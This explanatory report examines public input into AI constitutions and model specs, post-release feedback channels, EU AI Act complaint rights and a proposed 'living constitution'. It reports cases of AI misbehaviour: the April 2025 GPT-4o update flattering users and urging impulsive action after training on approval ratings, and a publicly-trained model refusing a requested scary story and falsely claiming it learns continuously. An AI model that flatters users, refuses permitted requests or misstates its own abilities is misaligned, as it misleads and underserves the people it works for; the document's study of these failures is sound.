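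Caputo objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. This is too harsh for the two groups that Polis identified, because the smaller one could block anything it disliked. The objection is stronger for minorities that Polis did not detect. If one participant in ten objects to a statement, everyone else agrees, and the objectors are spread evenly across both groups, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and passes. If the same objectors had formed a third group, the score would have been zero. Disabled people, for example, might vote together on a few statements that affect them and differ on the rest, in which case Polis would probably not give them their own group.

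A rule that selects for consensus also leaves out the questions people disagree about. Participants voted on one statement that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the groups, so the constitution contains neither. A user may still ask for advice that depends on that choice, and the model will answer without either statement to guide it.

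Vague statements do well under the same rule, since few people have a reason to object to them. One principle favours the response with "the most good qualities", and another favours the one that is "most acceptable". Huang and colleagues take the low level of disagreement as a sign of common ground. On half of the statements, the shares of votes for and against differed by at least 75 percentage points. They acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

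### What the public constitution changed

The 38 rules from Google DeepMind's focus groups were never built into a model, but Huang and colleagues trained one on the public constitution. They used Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which a language model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers use many such choices to train the final model. Caputo considers this more transparent than training on the choices of paid raters, because the public can read and debate a list of principles.

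The researchers trained a second model on the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written, which they called the standard constitution. They kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics problems answered correctly | 85.6% | 85.2% |
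| Helpfulness, in Elo points | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, in Elo points | 0 | 22 |

Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses, and here a model won when a human rater preferred its answer to another model's. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time. The gap was only just statistically significant.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers gave the models questions without enough information to answer them, to see whether the models would fall back on stereotypes. For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which is forgetful. The public model showed less bias than the standard model on all nine social dimensions in the test. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, perhaps because of the principle about accessibility.

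Huang and colleagues compared both models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, even though a broad sample of Americans had shaped its rules. They think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares their opinions.

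The public model was often more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model replied that it had no view on such a controversial claim. Other answers show how short principles can fail on requests that nobody anticipated. One principle favours the "least scary" response, and the public model refused to tell a frightening story to a user who had asked for one. Another favours responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was designed to learn continuously. The standard model answered, more accurately, that its training was fixed.

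The experiment shows that changing the constitution changed the model. It cannot show that public authorship caused the lower bias, because Anthropic's staff could have written the same 75 sentences and trained the same model. But the staff had not written them, which is the case for asking the public. The staff's constitution discouraged discrimination in general but had no principle about accessibility. Neither did the 21 seed statements, so participants raised the subject themselves.

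The researchers also did not measure how closely the model followed each principle. They picked some test prompts to bring out differences between the two constitutions, so the examples above are not a representative sample. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained this way follow specific principles.

### Ranking answers instead of rules

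Seeing a model's answers might lead people to reconsider the principles behind them, and OpenAI's method starts from such answers. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts. For each one, they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. They did not have to read the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

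OpenAI then built a "Model Spec Ranker" to rank the same four answers according to the Model Spec. The ranker was a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model, instructed to read the Spec and apply it. Suppose a user asks for a speech praising a senator. One answer supplies the speech, another adds criticisms, a third describes the senator neutrally and the last refuses. If most participants put the speech first and the ranker puts the refusal first, either the Spec differs from public opinion or the ranker has misread the Spec.

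Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it appears. OpenAI had previously trained the underlying model on data about human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably influenced its rankings. The ranker may have agreed with participants partly because it had already learned what people tend to like. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, that would mean the Spec contributed little to it.

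An average also hides disagreement among participants. OpenAI published the participants' criteria, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used them in *CoVal* to score new answers. In a test with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study, the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking of two answers about three-quarters of the time. They predicted an individual's preference only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

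In one prompt, a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. Some participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection, and others wanted a neutral tone without scolding. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each prompt, keeping up to four highly rated criteria that did not conflict. For this prompt, the list includes a warning about the law and a challenge to the stereotype. Like group-aware consensus, it omits what divided people, in this case the moral objection and the neutral tone. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter lists often reflect the dominant views among participants, and they published the full set of criteria so that others could examine the conflicts.

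### From rankings to changes in the Model Spec

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked at cases where participants and the ranker differed and drafted a change to the Spec. The ranker then ranked the answers again using the new text, and the system selected drafts that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI gave the reasoning model both large batches of conversations, to reveal broad patterns, and single conversations, to reveal subtle ones. The proposals overlapped substantially.

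In the other, a researcher read participants' preferences and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or had no bearing on each proposal.

The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read everything if there are many more participants. The automated method has a different weakness, because the same ranker identifies the disagreements and tests the remedies. If the ranker misinterprets a good rule, the system may rewrite the rule to fit that misinterpretation, even though a different model might have interpreted the original correctly.

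OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept. They treated some as clarifications, where the Spec was already meant to say what participants wanted but was worded unclearly, and others as changes of principle. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the study by the software vendor OwnYourAI, describes three of these decisions in detail.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
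| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever its subject, including a particular politician or party | Adopted | It clarified the existing rule, which already allowed general persuasive content |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It matched OpenAI's intentions but needed more research and safeguards |

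The refusal has a reasonable basis. A participant who ranks four answers to one prompt sees one persuasive message, but OpenAI must consider a campaign that generates a million, each adapted to its reader. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also notes that people may not fully weigh safety during a brief ranking exercise. As in the example of the two pantries, people's choices about single cases do not show what they think of the combined result.

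However, OpenAI could have described the risk of mass targeting to the people who favoured tailored content and asked whether they still wanted it. They might have changed their minds or proposed a limit, such as allowing a volunteer to adapt one letter to a neighbour. OpenAI does say that more consequential changes need further deliberation and expert advice. Its help page *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibits campaigns from creating individualised or segmented messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first.

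### Choices the participants did not make

In both projects, the developers made decisions before and after the public's contribution that affected the result.

| Decision | Anthropic's experiment | OpenAI's study |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | US adults who had recently read about and discussed generative AI | People in 19 countries who could read English |
| What they judged | Short statements about behaviour | Four answers to each prompt |
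| Whether they could raise a new subject | Yes, by submitting a statement | Only in comments and criteria for a given prompt |
| Who wrote the resulting rules | Researchers | A reasoning model or a researcher |
| Who approved them | Researchers | OpenAI's internal review |

Anthropic's experiment admitted only people who had read news about generative AI in the previous four months and discussed it with friends or family in the previous month. Huang and colleagues explain that pilot studies without this filter produced many spam-like submissions. They expected little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, and 42% of Americans had not heard of it. Those people could still encounter a chatbot at a bank or a benefits office. For communities with little experience of AI, Huang and colleagues recommend more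 education beforehand, which would cost more than a filter but exclude fewer people.

OpenAI acknowledges that requiring participants to read English introduced selection bias. Participants could write their explanations in their native language, which helped people who read English better than they write it, but not those who cannot read it.

Of the 21 seed statements, seven came from ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them and the final pool held 275 statements. But the seeds may have mattered more than that, since at least nine reappear almost word for word in the public constitution, including five of the seven from Anthropic's document. Part of the 50% overlap between the two constitutions therefore came from statements the researchers supplied. The seeds about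 obeying the user and about putting marginalised communities first did not get enough support from participants to be included.

OpenAI had more control over the starting material. According to Hitzig and colleagues, the company based the prompts on 12 parts of the Model Spec that it considered open to subjective judgment. Participants could not add prompts on subjects OpenAI had overlooked, so a principle like the one on accessibility could have emerged only if somebody had mentioned it while judging an answer about something else.

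The researchers set the cut-off at 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained 95. They wanted two documents of similar length so that their training method would work on both and the comparison would be fair, and they point out that no correct number exists. That is a sound reason in an experiment, but it means that fewer of the public's ideas would have counted if Anthropic had written a shorter constitution. Chance also played a part, because each statement can have received only about 139 votes on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group, so a few more votes could have moved a statement across the cut-off.

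Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should never provide misinformation", but the corresponding principle in the public constitution favours the response that is "least intended to provide misinformation". A false answer given in good faith would satisfy that principle but break the participants' rule. Several researchers merged statements independently, settled their differences by consensus and tried to change as little as possible. This limits any one person's bias, but, as with Google DeepMind's focus groups, nobody asked the participants to check the result.

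OpenAI also did not show participants its final proposals, and lists this among the study's limitations. It notes that being certain a proposal reflects people's views would require asking them again. This would have been practical, since 685 of them returned for the later test by Hitzig and colleagues, but that test asked them to rank new answers rather than approve the wording of a rule.

The public constitution includes principles favoring both answers "without filter" and answers that are as harmless as possible. Participants voted on each statement separately, so they never said which should take priority. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts and write that choosing between principles will need much more human input. OpenAI's participants did see concrete conflicts within an answer, but OpenAI acknowledges that they judged matters such as erotica without having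 to consider child safety.

Combining the two methods could correct some of the faults of each. A team could first let people propose and vote on rules, which would bring in subjects the developers had missed. It could then train a model on the draft rules and show the same people its responses, including the refused ghost story. If they objected, the team could revise the rule and ask again. Huang and colleagues themselves suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour and letting them discuss the statements. This process would take longer than an online survey, and the company would still have to decide whether to use the result.

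### Who writes the rules now

When Anthropic released its commercial Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this experiment.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. It is much longer than the 58 principles and explains more of the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Anthropic staff wrote it and asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. Experts may notice dangers that a survey would miss, but Anthropic decided whom to ask. In the 2023 experiment, a broad sample of adults had equal votes, although Anthropic decided how to use the votes.

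In February 2025 OpenAI said that it wanted much broader public input in future and had begun pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that any employee may comment on the Spec or propose a change, and that staff from several departments approve the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. Only OpenAI's staff can change the text, but the company reports that many changes have come from public feedback, which it gathers through forms, published criticism and projects such as collective alignment.

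The public's influence also depends on the type of rule. The Model Spec separates hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, from defaults, which apply unless a developer or user asks for something else. In the 2025 study, OpenAI warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in this hierarchy. The public therefore has the most say over rules that users can already change for themselves. OpenAI argues that defaults are powerful, which is plausible because many people never change a setting. But hard rules cover the gravest harms, and a user who disagrees with one cannot override it.

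Even an adopted change may take time to reach users. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and training can lag behind the Spec or teach something unintended. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Such tests could show participants whether a rule they influenced had changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's experiment could not show this for individual principles.

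OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style and wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz's main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show what the model should do in hard cases. Public judgments would also be most useful in hard cases, because almost everyone can endorse honesty or care in general.

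The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), commits to the principle that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. The current version gives direct control to a narrower group. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If a benefits office builds a claims assistant on an OpenAI model, the office and the caseworkers who use the assistant can give it instructions but claimants cannot, although the value of care requires the model to attend to the circumstances of the people its work affects.

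## Collecting feedback after release

Claimants who cannot give a claims assistant instructions can still report what it did to them, if the benefits office gives them a way to do so and reads the reports. These reports matter because some faults appear only after release, when a system handles cases that no workshop or test included. A team can learn about these faults through six main channels.

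| Channel | Whom it reaches | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings inside the product | Users who choose to rate an answer | Whether they liked it at the time | People may like an answer that later harms them |
| Complaints and appeals | People who know about a decision and feel able to challenge it | An alleged mistake, and whether a reviewer agreed | Few complaints may mean that people have given up |
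| Incident reports | Staff, outside researchers and journalists | Serious failures, in detail | The count can rise because reporting has improved |
| Audits by users | People willing to test a system | Types of error that developers missed | Testers look for faults, so they cannot show how common the faults are |
| Standing panels | The same people over months or years | How their views change, and why | Members become unusually well informed, and unhappy ones may leave |
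| Repeated trust surveys | A new sample each time | Changes in trust across a population | A small change may be due to chance |

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

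OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers against several "reward signals" and adjusting it to produce more answers that score well. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If 70% of ratings for a flattering answer are positive, compared with 60% for a candid one, training on that signal makes the model more likely to flatter, even though nobody decided that it should.

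OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by giving them to different users, those who tried the new model seemed to like it. However, none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, although the Model Spec discouraged it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI weighed their impressions against the users' approval and released the update.

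OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

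OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The user ratings probably amplified the shift, and in some cases the chatbot's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI gave no measurements of how much each change contributed, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer when they read it, so it is not evidence that the answer was true, that acting on it turned out well, or that the system is trustworthy. A user who asks whether to resign may welcome encouragement and regret resigning a month later, and the rating does not include the views of the family that depended on the salary. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, see a similar conflict in AI that supports public debate, where users may prefer validation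 to having their views challenged.

Ratings can still help a team find faults. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback after the release helped lead it to withdraw the update. The danger is in training a model to win approval. OpenAI first responded by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could catch advice that people come to regret, but it might miss a chatbot that keeps them happily dependent on it. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update.

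### Why ratings can miss most of the harm

Ratings also come from a small, unrepresentative group. In a hypothetical example, a benefits office launches a chatbot to advise claimants and pays for it by closing half its telephone lines. Of the 100,000 people who use the chatbot in the first month, 90,000 get good advice and 10,000 get bad advice that costs them money. Another 20,000 claimants cannot use it, and 8,000 of those miss a payment because they cannot get through by phone.

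Only 1% of users leave a rating. The rate is 1.1% among people who received good advice and 0.1% among people who received bad advice, many of whom discover the mistake weeks later.

| Group | People | People harmed | Positive ratings | Negative ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users given good advice | 90,000 | 0 | 990 | 0 |
| Users given bad advice | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Claimants who cannot use the chatbot | 20,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
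| **Total** | **120,000** | **18,000** | **990** | **10** |

The chatbot harmed 10% of its users, and the change as a whole harmed 15% of the people it affected, but only 1% of the ratings the office sees are negative. Collecting ten times as many ratings would not help if satisfied users remained 11 times as likely to respond as harmed ones.

A follow-up survey would give a better estimate. The office picks 2,000 users at random and messages them a month later, when the consequences are clearer. On average, this sample contains 1,800 people who received good advice and 200 who received bad advice. If 35% of the first group and 20% of the second reply, the office gets 630 + 40 = 670 replies, about 6% of which report harm.

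That is still too low, because harmed people remain less likely to answer. The office therefore picks 200 of the 1,330 people who did not reply and phones them until nearly all have answered. About 24 of them, or 12%, report harm. The office then counts each group in proportion to its size:

(670 × 6% + 1,330 × 12%) ÷ 2,000 = 10%

The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the office can be fairly confident that the chatbot harmed between 7% and 13% of its users. The office had to make the expensive phone calls to only 200 people.

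No message inside the chatbot will reach people who cannot use it. The office can draw 200 names at random from its list of claimants who have never used the chatbot, and then write, phone or visit. If 80 of them (40%) report a missed payment, the estimate for everyone affected becomes

(100,000 × 10% + 20,000 × 40%) ÷ 120,000 = 15%

Welfare advisers could find such people faster and help explain their problems. But claimants who seek advice are more likely than others to have a problem, so a sample recruited through advisers would probably overstate how common the harm is.

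The calculation assumes that people know when the chatbot has harmed them. Someone who never learns that they were entitled to more money will not report the loss in a survey. The office should therefore also have benefits specialists check a random sample of the chatbot's answers.

### Complaints, appeals and incident reports

A complaint usually concerns a particular event, which makes it easier to investigate than a rating. The number of complaints is harder to interpret. Suppose the office refuses 1,000 claims, 50 claimants appeal and 30 of them win. From these figures alone, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere between 30 and 980. The 60% success rate may not hold for the other 950 refusals, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but many people with good cases may also have given up. The office can narrow the range by re-examining a random sample of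 the refusals that nobody appealed.

Some claimants stay silent because they fear that complaining will trigger another investigation. A charity that passes on complaints anonymously may therefore hear about problems that the office does not.

Incident reports cover serious failures, such as a chatbot that reveals one claimant's records to another. A useful report records what happened, which version of the system was running, whom it harmed and how staff responded. If managers treat every report as a sign of poor work, staff will write fewer of them, and the most dangerous department may appear the safest. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news coverage, which is more likely to include dramatic failures than errors such as a wrong benefit payment.

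### Audits by users

Users may notice faults that developers did not think to test for, but few people have time to check thousands of outputs. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool to help them. A person rates a small number of online comments for toxicity, and the tool uses ratings from many earlier raters to predict how this person would judge the rest. It then shows where those predictions differ from the audited AI system's output, so the person can examine examples and write a report.

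Seventeen people without technical training used the tool to audit a popular model for detecting toxic comments. They found problems that formal audits had already identified, which is some evidence that the method works. They also raised problems that had received less attention. The model missed veiled forms of hate that reinforce stigma, and it wrongly flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed.

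The study had too few participants to show how many other faults the method would miss. The tool may also predict a person's opinion wrongly, so auditors need to read the comments themselves before reporting a pattern.

### How Wikipedia's editors correct its models

An audit improves a system only if someone acts on its findings. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have had unusually direct contact with the developers of the models that help them find vandalism. Halfaker and Geiger (2020) describe ORES, a service launched in 2015 that scored edits to the encyclopedia. Volunteers labelled sample edits by whether they damaged an article and whether the editor had acted in good faith, and developers trained models on the labels. Separating the two judgments matters because a newcomer who damages an article by accident needs help rather than a warning. ORES supplied only scores, and editors and the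 people who built their tools decided how to use them.

Editors of the Italian Wikipedia collected the model's false alarms and sorted them into types. One type involved corrections to the verb "to have". The developers found that the model was treating "ha" as laughter, a sign of an unserious edit in English, but "ha" means "has" in Italian. They removed "ha" from the list of informal words.

Editors could spot the pattern because they saw many edits alongside their scores. Benefits claimants see only their own cases, so a claimant could not discover a similar fault, but an advice charity that handles hundreds of cases might.

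The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has since replaced ORES with a service called Lift Wing. Its newer models predict whether other editors will revert an edit, and they learn from past reverts instead of labels that volunteers make for training. This saves volunteers work and makes it easier to serve smaller languages. In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023), Trokhymovych and colleagues used data from 47 languages to build such a system, and found it more accurate than ORES and less biased against certain groups of contributors. But a revert doesn't prove that an edit was bad. If experienced editors are too quick to undo newcomers' work, a model that learns from reverts may repeat their mistake.

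### Panels and repeated surveys

A standing panel can check whether an organisation keeps its promises. For example, twenty claimants who meet every three months could ask to see the clearer letters the office promised at their last meeting. Over time they learn how the system works, which improves their questions but makes them less like other claimants. Replacing a third of the members each year limits this difference, and interviewing people who leave early may reveal complaints they did not want to raise in meetings.

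Repeated surveys give the same trust scale to new respondents each time, and they need fairly large samples. If 60% of 400 claimants trust the chatbot in spring and 55% of another 400 do in autumn, the drop could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 7 points. The office would need about 750 people in each survey for a 5-point drop to exceed the margin.

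### When AI summarises the comments

Large services receive more comments than their staff can read. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck writes that AI can increasingly do in hours the sorting and summarising that once took teams days or weeks. She also warns that every summary affects what an institution does and doesn't hear.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu et al., 2025) tested whether such summaries neglect minority views. The researchers collected 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Language models summarised the opinions, and the researchers scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person.

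The summaries were less representative of people who saw themselves as a minority, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they divided people at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group sizes did not explain the results.

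Most people who felt they were in a minority did not hold unusual opinions. Some had written a common opinion, but hesitantly. Other participants held rare views without realising it, including one who thought tariffs helped restart conversations about race. A team therefore cannot protect minority views just by asking people whether they hold one.

A gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models in the study's main comparison. However, the scores came from an AI model that the researchers had trained on human ratings, and they correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (about 0.48). The study is therefore stronger evidence that the bias exists than of its exact size. Giving the models more opinions to work from stopped improving overall scores at about 100 opinions.

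Rare comments may be the most important. Suppose that five of 1,000 comments report that the benefits chatbot told someone to close a claim they needed. A summary stating that most people found the chatbot helpful would be accurate but would hide the danger. If staff read 100 comments at random, they would have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five. They would have to read about 450 to have a 95% chance.

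The office could instead use AI to flag every comment that might describe harm, and have staff read those comments in full. Staff should also read a random sample of the rest to check what the software missed. Noveck's article proposes letting readers trace a summary back to the evidence and letting the people it represents contest it. A claimant who lost a month's rent could then object to having that loss summarized as "some users found the advice confusing."

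### What NIST and the EU require

In its 2023 risk framework, NIST asks organisations to give users and affected communities ways to report problems and appeal outcomes, and to use this feedback when evaluating a system. It also asks them to plan for monitoring after release and to tell affected communities about incidents and errors. These provisions cover claimants as well as caseworkers, but the framework is voluntary.

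The EU's AI Act is binding, but some of its duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems. These systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The table reflects the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026).

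| Provision | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints (Article 85) | Lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the relevant authority | 2 August 2026 |
| Explanations (Article 86) | Lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output | 2 August 2026, but probably with little effect before 2 December 2027 |
| Impact assessments (Article 27) | Makes public bodies and some companies assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it | 2 December 2027 |

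Where a person complains depends on the system. The EU's AI Office handles complaints about systems whose model and product come from the same company, such as ChatGPT, and about AI within the largest online platforms. National authorities handle most others, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains. A complaint about a benefits office's own model would therefore go to a national authority. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because of delays in establishing these authorities.

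The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the form for contacting the AI Office, requires complainants to identify themselves, which may deter people who fear retaliation. An anonymous channel is open only to people with a professional connection to AI providers or deployers. Article 85, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, requires authorities to take complaints into account in market surveillance. That could lead to action against a system without refunding the complainant.

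The right to an explanation covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). The amendment did not change when this right takes effect, but the rules that classify benefits systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, people may have to rely on EU data protection law, which already requires some form of explanation for certain automated decisions.

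According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, an impact assessment must identify the groups a system is likely to affect and the specific risks to them. The version of the article reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya also requires a description of complaint mechanisms. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that an organisation must update the assessment when it considers that relevant facts have changed, and complaints could reveal such changes. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 does not require it, so a benefits office could complete the assessment without speaking to a claimant. If the office puts its model into service before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

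## Revising the criteria and recording what feedback changed

A system can meet every requirement its developers set and still harm people. The team repairs the system when a complaint shows that it doesn't meet a requirement, but if the complaint reveals something the requirements left out, the team has to change them, which also changes its working definition of trustworthy.

### One complaint, from receipt to reply

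In a hypothetical case, a woman who has found extra work asks the benefits office's chatbot whether she can close her claim. The chatbot replies that she can close it online at any time. This is true, and a specialist checking for accuracy would pass it. But her benefit no longer accepts new applicants, so if she closes her claim, she cannot get the benefit back when the extra work ends.

When she complains, the office gives the complaint a number, records which version of the chatbot answered her, and asks whether it may use her words in a test. A staff member then looks for similar cases and finds 11 other complaints about closing a claim. If the office groups only those 12, it will probably rewrite one answer. But nine more people complained about other steps, such as withdrawing an appeal, and each time the chatbot hadn't said the step was irreversible. The office had required the chatbot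 to give true answers, but not to warn people.

The office sends all 21 complaints to its Standards Panel, which is made up of six claimants, three caseworkers and three managers. The panel has 30 days to decide and must publish its reasons. Claimants who disagree will know whose decision to challenge. The panel adds a requirement that the chatbot warn users about any step they cannot reverse and offer them a call with a caseworker.

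Claimants and caseworkers write 60 test questions about irreversible steps. The old chatbot gives a warning on 22 of them and the revised one on all 60. A chatbot that still failed on 5% of such questions would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 60 (0.95^60 = 0.046). Another 60 questions, about easily reversible steps, check that the chatbot doesn't warn about everything.

Finally, the office writes to all 21 people to explain the new requirement and the test results. It also tells the first claimant how to seek compensation, because a better chatbot will not restore her benefit. Residents at a 2023 discussion in Amsterdam wanted this kind of reply. They thought meaningful participation should have a clear impact and a follow-up, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen conversation on the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*.

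### A constitution that records disagreement

A panel may have to write a rule before its members agree on one. For such cases, Beltoft and colleagues propose a "living constitution" for national AI models. Any participant could propose a provision or challenge an existing one, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide. The committee could revise one section without reopening the others.

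Each provision would cite a source that justifies it, such as a law or a code of professional ethics, so that people could challenge its basis. Beltoft and colleagues criticise Anthropic's current constitution for relying on the company's own arguments instead.

Every provision would also have one of three statuses:

| Status | When it applies | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Discussion ends without a material objection | One formulation |
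| Contested | Good-faith disagreement persists | A primary formulation and at least one minority formulation, with who proposed each and why |
| Underdetermined | The committee deliberately leaves a question open, for example because countries' laws conflict | Whatever the committee can fix, leaving the rest to be settled in use |

Anyone who wants a provision marked as contested must show that the disagreement continues after informed discussion, that it belongs to a group rather than to individuals, and that it concerns values rather than facts. For example, caseworkers on the Standards Panel might object that warnings will stop people from closing claims they ought to close. That objection does not qualify because the office can test the prediction. But if claimants want the chatbot to recommend a course of action and caseworkers think it should stay neutral, they disagree about values,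 and the text could include both positions.

Minority wording has the same standing as the primary wording. The same committee drafts both, because a separate body might draft the minority version less well. At each scheduled review, the committee reconsiders the contested provisions and may make a minority version the primary one, much as a later court can adopt an earlier judge's dissent. If one group's position stays in the minority through many revisions, the record gives auditors a reason to check whether others have gained undue control of the process.

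The rule that a disagreement must belong to a group could exclude people who share a problem but have never organised around it. Contested provisions are also hard to test, because a tester can't judge whether a model's answer is right until someone decides how the model should handle them. Beltoft and colleagues leave that decision to those who train and deploy the model, who can have it present several positions, follow the primary one by default or refer the question to a person.

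### Simulating bad faith

Beltoft and colleagues tested their process in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers, all assumed to be honest, held 25 seats, and randomly chosen citizens held the rest. Over 100 rounds, citizens proposed provisions and the committee voted on admitting them. Honest members recognised a harmful proposal 85% of the time, while members acting in bad faith voted for it 95% of the time.

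If half of all citizens act in bad faith, so do about 12.5 of the 25 citizens on the committee, which leaves 75% of the seats in good faith. A harmful proposal then receives, on average,

(12.5 × 0.95) + (37.5 × 0.15) = 17.5 votes

It needs 25 votes, so it usually fails. By the same arithmetic, a committee of only citizens would give it 27.5 and usually admit it. The document stayed stable largely because the simulation assumed honest developers.

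A simulation run passed if at least 90% of the document's provisions were harmless. The researchers called the process robust if at least 95% of runs passed.

| What citizens in bad faith did | Largest share of them the process withstood |
|---|---|
| Proposed harmful provisions | 55% |
| Half did each | 65% |
| Flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement | 80% |

When 60% of citizens proposed harmful provisions, 98% of the typical document was still harmless, but more than a quarter of runs failed. The failures probably happened because the committee was drawn at random and kept the same members throughout a run, and some draws included unusually many of the citizens proposing harmful provisions.

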